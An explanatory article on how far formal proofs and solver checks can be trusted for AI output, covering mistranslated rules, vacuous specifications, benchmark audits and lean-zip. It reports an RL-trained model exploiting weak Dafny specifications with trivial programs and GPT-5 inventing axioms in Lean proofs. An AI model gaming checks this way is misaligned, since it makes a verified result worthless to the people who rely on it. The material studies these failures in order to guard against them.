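Let $n$ mean that the student has a doctor's note and $l$ that the student may submit late. The policy is $n \rightarrow l$. The translation sets $n$ to true and drops the word "fake" because no variable represents it, so the solver correctly derives $l$. To fix this, the school could add a variable $g$ for a genuine note and change the rule to $(n \land g) \rightarrow l$. The student's sentence then makes $g$ false, and the rule no longer allows late submission. A student who claims that a fake note is genuine could still submit late, unless the school has another way to establish $g$.

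The checks also ignore text unrelated to the policy and can't flag off-topic replies. They support only US English, and because they need the complete reply, they can't check text as the model produces it. They don't detect prompt injection, where hidden instructions manipulate a model, because they process whatever text they receive as is. AWS recommends its other filters for that.

The checks report findings but don't block replies. If the customer's software sends every reply that isn't marked INVALID, unproved claims reach the user. The customer benefits from abstention only by programming the software to act on it.

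### What QWED's checks leave out

The gap between promises and stated limits is wider for QWED. Its older documentation offers a "Zero-Hallucination Warranty" for mathematics, logic and code. Elsewhere in the same document, QWED's developers write that the software works when a developer using it supplies the expected values, schemas or contracts and the model produces structured output. They write that it doesn't work when specifications come from natural language, outputs are free text or no engine covers the domain. These limits exclude most conversations with a chatbot. They also seem to exclude one of the document's own examples, in which a user asks in English, "If all A are B, and x is A, is x B?" and a language model translates the question for the solver.

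For fact-checking, QWED compares texts with a method called TF-IDF. It gives each word in a passage a weight:

$$w = \mathrm{tf} \times \log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}}$$

Here $\mathrm{tf}$ is how often the word occurs in the passage, $N$ is the number of passages, and $\mathrm{df}$ is the number of passages that contain the word. Rare words get more weight than common ones, and two texts score as similar if they share heavily weighted words. The developers chose this method because people can inspect it and the same query always gets the same score. The method is deterministic, but it isn't a proof, because "the treaty was signed in 1842" and "the treaty was never signed in 1842" share almost all their words and can score as very similar. For images and some kinds of reasoning, QWED could fall back on a language model, and the developers said they labelled those results HEURISTIC.

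A bug report on version 5.0.0 of QWED described a case where such a fallback could decide the verdict. When the deterministic comparison was inconclusive, the fact verifier could call a language model and let its output overwrite the result. In the report's example, sources disagreed about whether a treaty was finally signed in 1841 or 1843, and the user had asked for a confidence of at least 0.95. The user could then receive the model's guess as the verdict of a deterministic tool. The report argued that the verifier should "fail closed", withholding approval when the result is uncertain, and that the model's output should serve only as advice.

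It is unclear whether or when the developers fixed this defect. The 5.1.0 release notes that devops-actions reposted in April 2026 list seven fixes for places where the software was too permissive, including its handling of unknown tools, ambiguous mathematics and logic rules. None mentions the fact verifier. By version 9.1.0, from November 2026, QWED classed fact-checking as advisory and did not list the fact engine among the advisory engines that can return VERIFIED. If the software matches this description, a model's opinion can no longer turn a doubtful fact into a verified one. That suggests a fix, but the documentation doesn't mention the defect or confirm that the fallback is gone.

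The current version of QWED also abstains more often. It returns UNVERIFIABLE for claims that no engine covers. It does the same for results from the statistics engine, because running a calculation successfully doesn't show that it was the right calculation. When a user asks a question in ordinary language, QWED doesn't approve the result for use even if an engine has verified the translated expression, because it can't yet verify that the translation matches the question. The developers list exceptions where the software doesn't reliably fail closed, including its logic and image checks and mathematical requests without an equals sign.

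### Answers that are only partly proved

Many replies mix claims that a system can check with claims it can't. Suppose the chatbot tells the employee, "You are entitled to 20 days, and August is a quiet month to take them." The solver can prove that she gets 20 days, but the policy has no variable for quiet months. If the company puts one "verified" badge on the whole reply, she will reasonably assume the badge covers the advice about August too. The company could delete that advice or mark it as unchecked.

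The same difficulty arises within a chain of reasoning. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) tested five language models on 817 logic problems each. Each problem gave some premises in English and a claim for the model to label true or false, and most problems also allowed the label uncertain. The model proposed a series of reasoning steps and a verdict. A translation module turned each step, with the premises it cited, into first-order logic for Prover9, an automatic theorem prover. The system kept only the steps that Prover9 could prove. It returned verdicts of true or false unchanged, but when the verdict was uncertain, Prover9 tried to settle the claim from the original premises and the proved steps.

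On the three benchmarks that allowed "uncertain", Prover9 proved 93% of the steps, or about 4.1 of the 4.4 in a typical answer. It rejected only 2.8% of steps that applied the rule "if A then B; A; therefore B", but 21.5% to 28.7% of steps that combined several inferences or reworded something. A rejected step could still be correct, since the translation might have failed.

Even when every step passed, the models' verdicts were often wrong. On FOLIO, a set of problems written by experts, the models were right 87.4% of the time when all their steps passed and 78.5% when only some did. On ProverQA, whose problems need six to nine steps, the figures were 65.3% and 57.1%. The models erred mainly because they stopped too early. They answered "uncertain" for 47.4% of the ProverQA problems that had a definite answer, usually after a series of valid steps about half as long as a successful one.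 The share of proved steps therefore helps indicate how far to trust a verdict, but it doesn't prove that the verdict is correct.

In the study, the prover supplied only 378 of the 4,085 final answers, or about 9%. Another 2,500 were true-or-false verdicts that came straight from the models without proof, and the rest remained uncertain. Canoğlu and Qara state that their system certifies the proved steps and the prover's own labels, but not the verdicts it passes through. Of the prover's 378 labels, 326 were correct. Most of the 52 errors came from self-contradictory translations, from which the prover could prove anything.

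The prover also must not use unproved steps in later proofs. When the researchers let it use every step the models proposed, including the rejected ones, it changed 89 correct "uncertain" verdicts to wrong ones, up from 19.

### Accuracy and coverage

A system that answers only with a proof may be right every time and still leave most users without an answer. Its coverage is the product of three shares:

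$$\text{coverage} = e \times a \times f$$

Here $e$ is the share of questions that the system can express formally, $a$ is the share of those for which it has agreed premises, and $f$ is the share of questions with agreed premises for which it finds a proof in time. Suppose the system receives 1,000 questions, with $e = 0.6$, $a = 0.5$ and $f = 0.7$. It can express 600 of them, has premises for 300 and finds proofs for 210. If the translations and premises are correct, its accuracy on those 210 accepted answers is 100%. Its coverage is 21%, and the other 790 questions get no answer.

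Canoğlu and Qara measured a similar gap when they had models translate each problem as a whole and used Prover9 to decide the answers. The ProverQA problems included 70 false claims, and each of the five models attempted all of them, for 350 attempts. The system returned "false" about 197 times, and about 194 of those verdicts were correct (98.5%). In the other 156 attempts it failed to identify the false claim, mostly because it answered "uncertain". On ProofWriter, whose computer-generated problems are easier to translate, every "true" or "false" verdict was correct, and the system identified 95.7% of both the true and the false claims.

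Accuracy doesn't automatically rise when coverage falls. When the same system returned "true" on ProverQA, it was right only 82% of the time. Prover9 had proved the formulas it received, so the most likely explanation is that some of them didn't match the English.

Whether low coverage is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake does. Compare the imaginary system above with a language model that answers all 1,000 questions and gets 850 right and 150 wrong. If a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model's answers are worth $850 - 150k$ and the proved answers are worth 210. The two are equal when $k$ is about 4.3. The unchecked model is more useful for suggesting where to eat lunch, since a mistake there does little harm, but the system that leaves 79% of questions unanswered is the better choice for drug doses, where one error can outweigh hundreds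 of correct answers.

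## How often does the formal statement differ from the question?

A proof checker receives formulas rather than the employee's question, and it runs as usual even if a formula means something different from the original sentence. How often that happens depends on who translates and how hard the material is. One model trained to criticise its own translations still got the meaning wrong about one time in eight. Human experts got it wrong more than one time in three in one popular collection of theorems.

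### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Suppose the model that translates the leave policy in the staff handbook turns "at least 12 months" into "more than 12 months". The rules become:

$$(m > 12 \land h \ge 30) \rightarrow d = 20$$

$$\lnot(m > 12 \land h \ge 30) \rightarrow d = 10$$

An employee who works 32 hours a week asks about her leave on the day she completes 12 months, so $m = 12$ and $h = 32$. Since 12 is not more than 12, the second rule applies and gives $d = 10$. A solver will prove this result and produce a valid certificate, although the handbook entitles her to 20 days.

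Testing examples may not reveal the mistake. If the system counts whole months, the two versions give different answers only for staff with exactly 12 months. The company could test the chatbot on dozens of typical employees without including any of these staff.

The computer scientist Randy Pollack separates two questions in his late-1990s essay *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*. The first is whether a text is a derivation in a given formal system, which a simple program can check. The second is whether the proved formula means what people say it means. That question is informal, so somebody has to read the formula and the definitions it uses. They can skip the proof, which may run to millions of lines.

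A statement can also go wrong by gaining a premise. This Lean theorem "proves" that the employee gets 25 days:

```lean
theorem leave25 (d : Nat) (extra : d = 25) : d = 25 := extra
```

The proof is valid, and `#print axioms` reports no axioms, because `extra` is a condition of the theorem, not an axiom. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a real case from quantum complexity theory, in which the team at one stage turned an unproved premise into an explicit condition of the main theorem. Their axiom audit could not detect such conditions, so they relied on other automated checks and on mathematicians reading the statement.

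### Error rates in mathematics

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, had experts check human-written formal statements from two standard test collections. The experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the statements in miniF2F, a collection of high-school competition problems, and 38.5% of those in ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate theorems.

Language models make similar mistakes. They misread the scope of "every" and "some", leave out conditions that the text only implies, and mishandle edge cases like the employee with exactly 12 months' service. A statement can have all these faults and still compile, meaning that Lean accepts it as well formed. Goedel-V1-32B-Workbook, a specialised model, was tested on 644 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. 62.1% of its statements compiled, but only 9.3% both compiled and matched the problem. For GPT-5 the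 figures were 61.6% and 45.8%.

The team's own model, ReForm, writes a formal statement, then critiques and rewrites it until it finds no more discrepancies. Training rewards accurate critiques as well as a correct final statement. The larger version reached 83.1% and 62.3% on the Putnam problems.

Another language model decided whether the statements matched, and such judges are unreliable. Chen and colleagues tested seven of them on 859 items that experts had labelled. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts 85.8% of the time, and about 16% of the statements it approved were wrong. The team therefore had people check the smaller ReForm model's output, and they judged 86.1% of its miniF2F statements and 69.4% of its ProofNet statements correct. Many of the incorrect ProofNet statements didn't compile. In both collections, about 12% of the statements that compiled had the wrong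 meaning. Newer models may well do better, but these errors in meaning are the failures that matter here, because a prover can try to prove a statement that compiles.

Errors in a test collection carry over to the proofs that AI systems produce for it. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited the public releases of three proof-writing models. They found 635 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B, all of which passed a kernel-level check that allowed reliance on Lean's compiler. The third release, from Goedel-Prover-V2, contained the original problem statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs. The team then compared the formal statements with the English problems and scored 15.2% of DeepSeek's items on the miniF2F test problems as misaligned.

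That score comes from SBERT, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The score measures resemblance, which is only a proxy for equivalent meaning. "At least 12 months" and "more than 12 months" resemble each other closely but mean different things, and a correct formula in unusual notation may not resemble the English.

Yang and colleagues point out that their 15.2% is within 1.2 percentage points of the experts' 16.4%, but two methods can flag similar shares of statements without flagging any of the same ones. Without an item-by-item comparison, the expert figure is the better estimate of how often miniF2F's statements are wrong, and the SBERT score can at most suggest which statements to read first.

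### Different formulas, same verdict

The mistranslated leave rule gives nearly everyone the right answer. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* examines this kind of error, where a wrong formula leads to the same verdict as the right one. It compares 950 language-model translations of 197 problems with reference translations. All 950 ran successfully, but 260 gave the same verdict as the reference translation without being equivalent to it.

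Two formulas $A$ and $B$ are equivalent if these two combinations are both impossible:

$$A \land \lnot B \qquad\qquad B \land \lnot A$$

A solver can test both. It finds that $m = 12$, $h = 32$ and $d = 20$ satisfy the handbook's policy $A$ but not the mistranslated policy $B$, so the two differ.

The 260 translations make up 27% of the sample, but the rate in everyday use may differ. Using such a translation once does no harm, because the verdict happens to be right. But a company applies the same translated policy to all its staff, and eventually someone reaches exactly 12 months.

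The equivalence test needs a correct reference, which a deployed system doesn't have. The researchers therefore compared ways of spotting bad translations without one. They measured how often each method scored an equivalent translation above a non-equivalent one. Guessing gets 50%, and so does the solver's verdict, which is the same for both translations. A vote among five translations reached 86.3%, and the researchers' own model, which they trained on examples that a solver had labelled, reached 96.1%.

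That model was much weaker on unfamiliar material and scored 64.2% on one collection of logic puzzles. It had also learned to predict equivalence to a reference, which isn't quite the same as matching the text. The researchers had a panel of language models judge which of a set of disputed translations captured the text's meaning. By the same measure, their model agreed with the panel's majority 67.9% of the time, while an ordinary model judge reached 77.8%.

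### Independent translations and Amazon's 99%

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks rely on repeated translation. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method "exceeds 99% soundness". A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the details.

Three language models each translate a question and its answer into premises $P$ and a conclusion $C$. For each pair, a solver computes a confidence score, which is the share of the three translations that imply "if $P$ then $C$" without contradicting $P$. Because the solver compares meaning rather than wording, $d = 20$ and $\lnot(d \neq 20)$ count as agreement. By default, all three translations must agree.

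The team tested this on 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies, 377 of which had correct answers. They made most of the faulty pairs by editing correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the answer. The system processed each pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Language models had translated the policies, and nobody had reviewed the translations.

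| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Faulty answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Three translations, two agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% | 99.2% |
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |

An and colleagues don't use "soundness" in the logical sense. Here it is a statistic, the share of all decisions that aren't wrong approvals:

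$$1 - \frac{10}{1689} \approx 99.4\%$$

A system that approved nothing would score 100% by this measure, and one that approved every answer in the test would score 67%, because two thirds of the answers were correct. Readers therefore need the other scores in the table to interpret this one. Amazon's system approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong. It approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. Its overall accuracy, the share of all answers it correctly classified as valid or not valid, was 42.4%.

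AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". If that refers to the same measure, it means that a given request has less than a 1% chance of ending in a wrong approval, not that 99% of approvals are right. An and colleagues say they chose this measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to go wrong. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report how many correct answers the system approves.

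Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, largely because the system approved fewer answers overall. Correct approvals also fell, from 317 to 169. Having the chatbot rewrite rejected answers can recover some of the lost approvals. On human-reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting with the system's feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

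Repeated translation doesn't protect against a mistake in the rules, because the system translates the rules once and then reuses them. With the faulty leave rule, all three models would correctly record $m = 12$, $h = 32$ and the chatbot's answer $d = 10$. Their translations would match, so the system would return VALID for the wrong answer.

Agreement is also weak evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes. If each of three models misreads a sentence 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three misread it only 0.1% of the time. But if the errors come from ambiguous sentences, all three may misread the same ones, and the rate could stay near 10%. An and colleagues found an ambiguous sentence in an airline's refund policy, which says passengers may get a refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether those who still took the flight qualify. *Neurosymbolic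 Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a model may choose one reading of such a text without flagging the ambiguity. The paper's system screens each requirement for ambiguity before formalizing it.

In the airline case, people spent several hours reviewing the rules. Before the review, the system approved 13 answers in a small test, and 2 of them were wrong. Afterwards it approved 20, all correct, which was 45.5% of the correct answers, up from 25%. This suggests that review is worth the effort, but the reviewers had used some of the tests while revising the rules. With only 20 approvals, a system that wrongly approved answers 14% of the time would have a 5% chance of showing no errors.

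### Translating back into prose

Another way to check a formula is to translate it back into English and compare the result with the original. In *VeriTrans*, Liu and Srivastava (2026) tried this on 2,100 specifications from a logic benchmark. A language model translated each specification into a formula and then back into English. The system scored the similarity of the two English texts with TF-IDF, the word-weighting method that QWED also uses, and accepted the formula if the score was at least 75%.

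About 68% of the formulas passed the filter. Roughly 94% of those led to the right solver verdict, compared with 94.46% of the whole set, so filtering left the error rate about the same. The 94% may also overstate how many formulas are correct, because a formula can produce the right verdict without having the right meaning. Liu and Srivastava write that the comparison doesn't test whether text and formula are equivalent. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, back-translation picked the better of two translations only 57.8% of the time, barely more often than guessing.

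In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett replace the text comparison with a logical one. Their system formalizes a statement, translates the formula into English, formalizes the translation, and uses a formal tool to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the system identifies which step went wrong and tries to repair it. The team tried this on the Texas Transportation Code and the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code.

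This round-trip check catches inconsistent models, but it can miss a consistent mistake. Suppose the model first wrongly turns "at least 12 months" into $m > 12$. If it then correctly translates $m > 12$ as "more than 12 months" and that phrase back into $m > 12$, the two formulas match despite the initial error.

A person who compares the new English with the handbook could notice the change. Amazon's system helps by showing reviewers the rules in structured English. It uses fixed templates such as "if … then …" instead of a language model, which could hide an error when translating the rules back into English. It can also have a solver generate test cases from the rules. A reviewer who sees "12 months, 32 hours: 10 days" has a good chance of spotting the mistake, but only if the solver generates that case.

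### Trying to prove the opposite

If a theorem is true and its formal version is false, the translation must be wrong. A system can look for such errors by trying to prove the negation of the formal statement or find a counterexample. ProofGate includes such a test. A related test checks whether a theorem's premises contradict each other, which would make the theorem vacuously true.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems. Automated checkers raised 4,833 possible defects. A program could certify 398 of these as real, for instance by giving a counterexample or showing that a theorem was vacuous. The defects distorted the published scores of AI provers in both directions. Provers lose points on false statements, which can't be proved, even when they might have solved the intended problem, and they gain easy points on statements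 that were accidentally simplified.

These tests only find statements that are false or empty, so a true statement that answers a different question passes. The mistranslated leave policy also passes, because it is consistent even though it differs from the company's policy.

### Erdős Problem 124

In late 2025, Harmonic announced that Aristotle had proved Problem 124 on a website that collects the open questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem starts from a set of bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, and asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power used at most once. The bases $d_1, \dots, d_k$ must satisfy

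$$\frac{1}{d_1 - 1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_k - 1} \ge 1$$

For 3, 4 and 7 the sum is $\frac12 + \frac13 + \frac16 = 1$.

The version Aristotle proved allows the zeroth power of each base, which is 1. The available numbers are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. A known theorem, Brown's criterion, covers such lists. If a list starts with 1 and each later number is at most one more than the total of those before it, every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list.

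The condition on the bases guarantees this. For any number $N$ in the list after the initial 1s, the powers of a base $d$ that are smaller than $N$ add up to at least $\frac{N-1}{d-1}$. Adding these totals for all the bases gives at least $N - 1$, as the criterion requires.

The intended problem leaves out the zeroth powers. The list for the same bases then begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and the argument fails at the first number. Some small numbers, such as 5 and 8, can't be reached, and it is much harder to show that every sufficiently large number can be.

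Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) quotes the mathematician Boris Alexeev of Harmonic, who believed that the Lean statement was a faithful version of "(a strengthening of) the conjecture stated on this page". It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis", which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, and that nobody had noticed this until Alexeev ran Aristotle on it. The Lean statement therefore matched the written problem but not the one Erdős meant to ask.

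None of the automated remedies would have caught this. Independent translations would have matched each other, a translation back into English would have matched the website, and an attempt to prove the negation would have failed because the statement is true. Finding the error requires someone who knows the problem well enough to distrust an easy solution.

### Expert reading

In a later post about the First Proof challenge, in which mathematicians set ten research problems for AI systems, Tao wrote that a Lean proof can provide extremely high confidence when used correctly. But if an AI system writes the Lean code without an expert's supervision, he warned, the certificate may be "unsatisfactory or even worthless". The code may add axioms beyond the standard three or use malicious metaprogramming (code that manipulates Lean itself). Tao also warned that the formal statement may contain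 a subtle error that makes it provable on a technicality, especially if an AI system also wrote the statement.

So far there is little sign that models seek out such technicalities. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, where the models had to write their own premises in Lean. Between 87% and 99% of the results compiled, and the researchers found no systematic gaming when a model wrote the statement and proof together. When they separated the two steps, GPT-5 sometimes invented axioms during the proof, which the researchers could detect by comparing the steps. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first step, which the comparison didn't reveal because the proof was consistent with the mistranslation.

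The obvious precaution is to settle the formal statement before anyone starts looking for a proof. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommends publishing "challenge files" that state well-known open problems and leave the proofs blank. A tool called Comparator can then confirm that a submitted proof proves exactly the statement in the file. A trusted person still has to write the challenge file, and Rute warns that it could be wrong too.

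For a famous conjecture, many experts can examine one short statement over several years. In the same discussion, Elliot Glazer thought the Lean statement of the Riemann Hypothesis had already been checked this way. An ordinary theorem in a new paper gets far less attention. Timothy Chow thought the average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in the text, even if the author is honest and helpful.

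*M2F* (2026), which describes the automatic translation of whole textbooks into Lean, reports that people checked every theorem and lemma used as a proof target in one of its evaluations. The team used language models only to sort the statements, because models that review one another's work can miss the same errors. The reviewers found nothing to correct. This is much better than the error rates in miniF2F and ProofNet would suggest, but the team kept no record of individual checks in the early runs, so outsiders can't tell how thorough those checks were.

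The ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 show how much people still have to read after Lean accepts a proof. An internal model produced the results, in fields from geometry to quantum information. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized the results. Each main result has a Lean proof with no `sorry`. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these results, one to three for each, and found no confirmed error in any main result that had survived further scrutiny.

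They distinguish the proposition in Lean from the theorem in the manuscript and from the achievement the company advertises. Lean checks only the proposition. Some of the assessments covered whether the proposition matches the manuscript, but the audit's table of what reviewers examined in each chapter doesn't list that comparison for any of the ten chapters. The 18 assessments did not necessarily come from 18 independent reviewers. For one result, on the volumes of convex bodies, a reviewer found several steps in the written proof too compressed to verify and asked for major revision.

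Expert readers can also mistranslate. An early assessment of the result on quantum games reported that a condition in the proof was reversed. The condition concerned the probability of failure, which the manuscript marked with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer read a condition about success. The objection was plausible for the formula without the bar, and Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

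## What if the specification is incomplete or wrong?

A formal statement can match its author's words exactly and still leave out something the author wanted. Suppose someone needs a program to sort a list of numbers and specifies that "the output is in order". An empty list is in order because it has no items to be out of order. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list therefore meets the specification, and a sound checker will accept a proof that it does.

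This is the program in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a specification with the help of an SMT solver:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each valid input. A specification can also have a precondition, which defines the valid inputs.

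To exclude the empty list, the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. If it only requires every number in one list to appear in the other, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The line `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)` prevents this by requiring each item to appear the same number of times in both lists. For a list of whole numbers, exactly one output then meets both conditions.

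Other uses need further conditions. If a company sorts its staff by length of service, two people with 14 months each can come out in either order, even if the payroll department needs them to stay in alphabetical order. Neither condition limits the running time, so a program could try every possible order until it finds the right one, and a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orders.

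### Incomplete, vacuous and contradictory specifications

An incomplete specification, such as "the output is in order", accepts wrong results as well as right ones. A vacuous specification excludes nothing. *VerusEval* (2026), a paper on specifications that language models write, gives two ways this can happen: the postcondition is always true, or no input can meet the precondition. A contradictory specification contains conditions that can't all hold at once.

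| Specification | Fault | What a sound verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Incomplete | Correct programs and some wrong ones |
| The output has at least zero items | Vacuous: always true | Any program that finishes without crashing |
| If the input has more than five items and fewer than three, the output is in order | Vacuous: contradictory precondition | Any program |
| The output is a reordering of the input and is also one item longer than the input | Contradictory postcondition | No program |

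(*VerusEval* calls a specification complete if it excludes no correct result and sound if it accepts no wrong one. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, uses the two words the other way round.)

A contradictory postcondition does little harm, because the verifier rejects every program and somebody notices. Contradictory premises are dangerous because they make every statement provable. Suppose the company in the leave example decides that staff with less than 18 months' service should get 10 days, and adds a rule without deleting the old ones:

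$$m < 18 \rightarrow d = 10$$

An employee with 14 months' service works 32 hours a week. The rules now allow a proof that she gets 25 days:

1. By the old rule, $d = 20$.
2. Therefore $d = 20$ or $d = 25$, since an "or" statement needs only one true part.
3. By the new rule, $d = 10$, so $d \neq 20$.
4. From lines 2 and 3, $d = 25$.

Every line follows from the premises or from earlier lines, so a sound checker accepts the proof. Replacing $d = 25$ with any other statement, on any subject, gives a valid proof of that statement.

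The contradiction affects only staff who have 12 to 17 months' service and work at least 30 hours a week. A solver that tests the rules alone will find them consistent, because they can all hold for someone with two years' service, for example. To catch the problem, the system has to repeat the test with each employee's facts included.

### Verified programs with nothing to verify

Some studies of AI-written code report high verification rates even though the verifier had very little to check. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote Dafny programs for HumanEval, a collection of 164 short programming tasks, with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had confirmed basic properties, such as termination, but not that the program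 did the task.

The model was following a published method whose prompt included test cases but no postcondition. Dafny assumes such test cases pass when it verifies a program, and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the reporting of a single verification rate, not the method.

Their own system requires each program's postcondition to refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one collection of Rust tasks, and 14.8% failed on another. Weak specifications probably caused many of these failures, though a faulty test or an error in converting Dafny to Rust would also make a verified program fail.

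Models that write their own specifications often omit requirements. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited Lean specifications written by Claude and found that missing constraints were more common than constraints with the wrong meaning. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) found that Kimi-K2.7-Code produced the same number of verified Rust programs with its own specifications as with reference ones. But its own specifications covered fewer of the requirements, and its score for achieving both verification and requirement coverage was 34 percentage points lower.

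The blog post *Hallucination Detection on FVAPPS* describes a task whose specification is missing a requirement. The task is to find the length of the longest string in a list that can't be made by deleting letters from any other string in the list, or to return −1 if no such string exists. The specification's three theorems require that the result is −1 or at least zero, that it doesn't exceed the length of the longest string, and that for a list with one string it equals that string's length.

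DeepSeek v3 wrote a program that ignores duplicates. Given "aaa", "aaa" and "aa", it returns 3, but the answer should be −1 because "aaa" appears twice. The result 3 is consistent with all three theorems, and an automated search found no counterexamples to them. The task's ordinary tests did expose the error.

### Training models on weak specifications

A human programmer given the specification "the output is in order" will usually write a real sorting program anyway, because the programmer knows what sorting is for. A model trained to satisfy a verifier gets no extra reward for doing so. If returning an empty list earns the full reward, training will favour it as the easiest solution.

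Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), documents this in Dafny. Tan used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming tasks, each with a formal specification. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A program earned 1 point if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. On 265 tasks held back from training, the average score rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, which the thesis reports as 2.2% and 58.1%.

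Tan then read some of the programs. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's entire solution was `result := 0`. In another task, the specification included a function that calculated a farm's area, and the postcondition required the result to equal that function's output. The model's program called that function. Unlike the Cowbell Packing program, this one is correct, but it earned full marks without showing that the model could work out the answer.

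The reward system already gave no reward to programs that changed the specification or switched off verification. The model had satisfied the specifications as written. Tan inspected only five held-out tasks at each stage of training, so the thesis shows how the model exploited weak specifications but not how much of the 58.1% came from doing so.

To remove such tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate specifications for faithfulness, difficulty and how much of the solution they gave away. This cut a larger collection from 2,334 tasks to 1,149. The same 7-billion-parameter model did much worse on these, ending with an average reward of 9.7%. Tan then trained a larger model, which could make up to four attempts and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. It ended with 31.1% of the tasks verified.

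| Figure | Model and tasks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% to 58.1% | 7 billion parameters, original tasks | Average reward for one attempt, before training and at its peak |
| 9.7% | 7 billion parameters, filtered tasks | Average reward for one attempt, after training |
| 31.1% | 30 billion parameters, filtered tasks | Share of tasks verified within four attempts, after training |

The 58.1% includes 0.1 points for each program that only compiled, so the actual pass rate was between about 53%, if every unverified program compiled, and 58.1%, if none did. The 9.7% and 31.1% figures come from different models, measures and numbers of attempts, although the thesis's abstract describes the change as an improvement in the verified pass rate. A fairer baseline for the larger model is the 5.4% of tasks it solved within four attempts before training. In a sample of its later work, 87 of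 90 verified programs passed on the first attempt, so it had mostly learned to write better first drafts rather than to repair failed ones.

### lean-zip

A specification can also be correct but cover only part of the software. In 2026, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that if lean-zip compresses and then decompresses any data smaller than a gigabyte, it returns the original data exactly.

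*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent was set to attack the software that April. The agent was given the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. It used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any cause a fault, and completed about 105 million runs in 19 hours.

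It found two faults, the first in the code that reads ZIP archives. Each archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte archive that listed its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. An attacker could use such a file to take down a service. The agents that built lean-zip hadn't proved any theorems about this part of the code.

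The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$ bytes of memory, but it calculates the total with 64-bit numbers, which return to zero after $2^{64} - 1$. If $n = 2^{64} - 1$, the total becomes 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may write far more than that, overwriting other data. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 when the post appeared, and a fix was pending. It didn't invalidate the proofs, because it was outside the kernel, but the guarantee for the running program had assumed that the runtime worked.

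The agent found no memory errors in the code that the proofs covered. The blog's author calls this the remarkable result and compares it with CompCert, a C compiler in which researchers had previously found bugs only in the unverified parts. On this reading, verification worked wherever the developers applied it, and they should apply it to more of the code.

On the less favourable reading, people use the program to open archives, not just to run its compression code. A tiny file could crash it, even though its makers presented it as verified from end to end. The main theorem concerns data that lean-zip compressed itself, but an attacker would supply a file made another way. The theorem would also hold if the compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged, so it needs other theorems alongside it.

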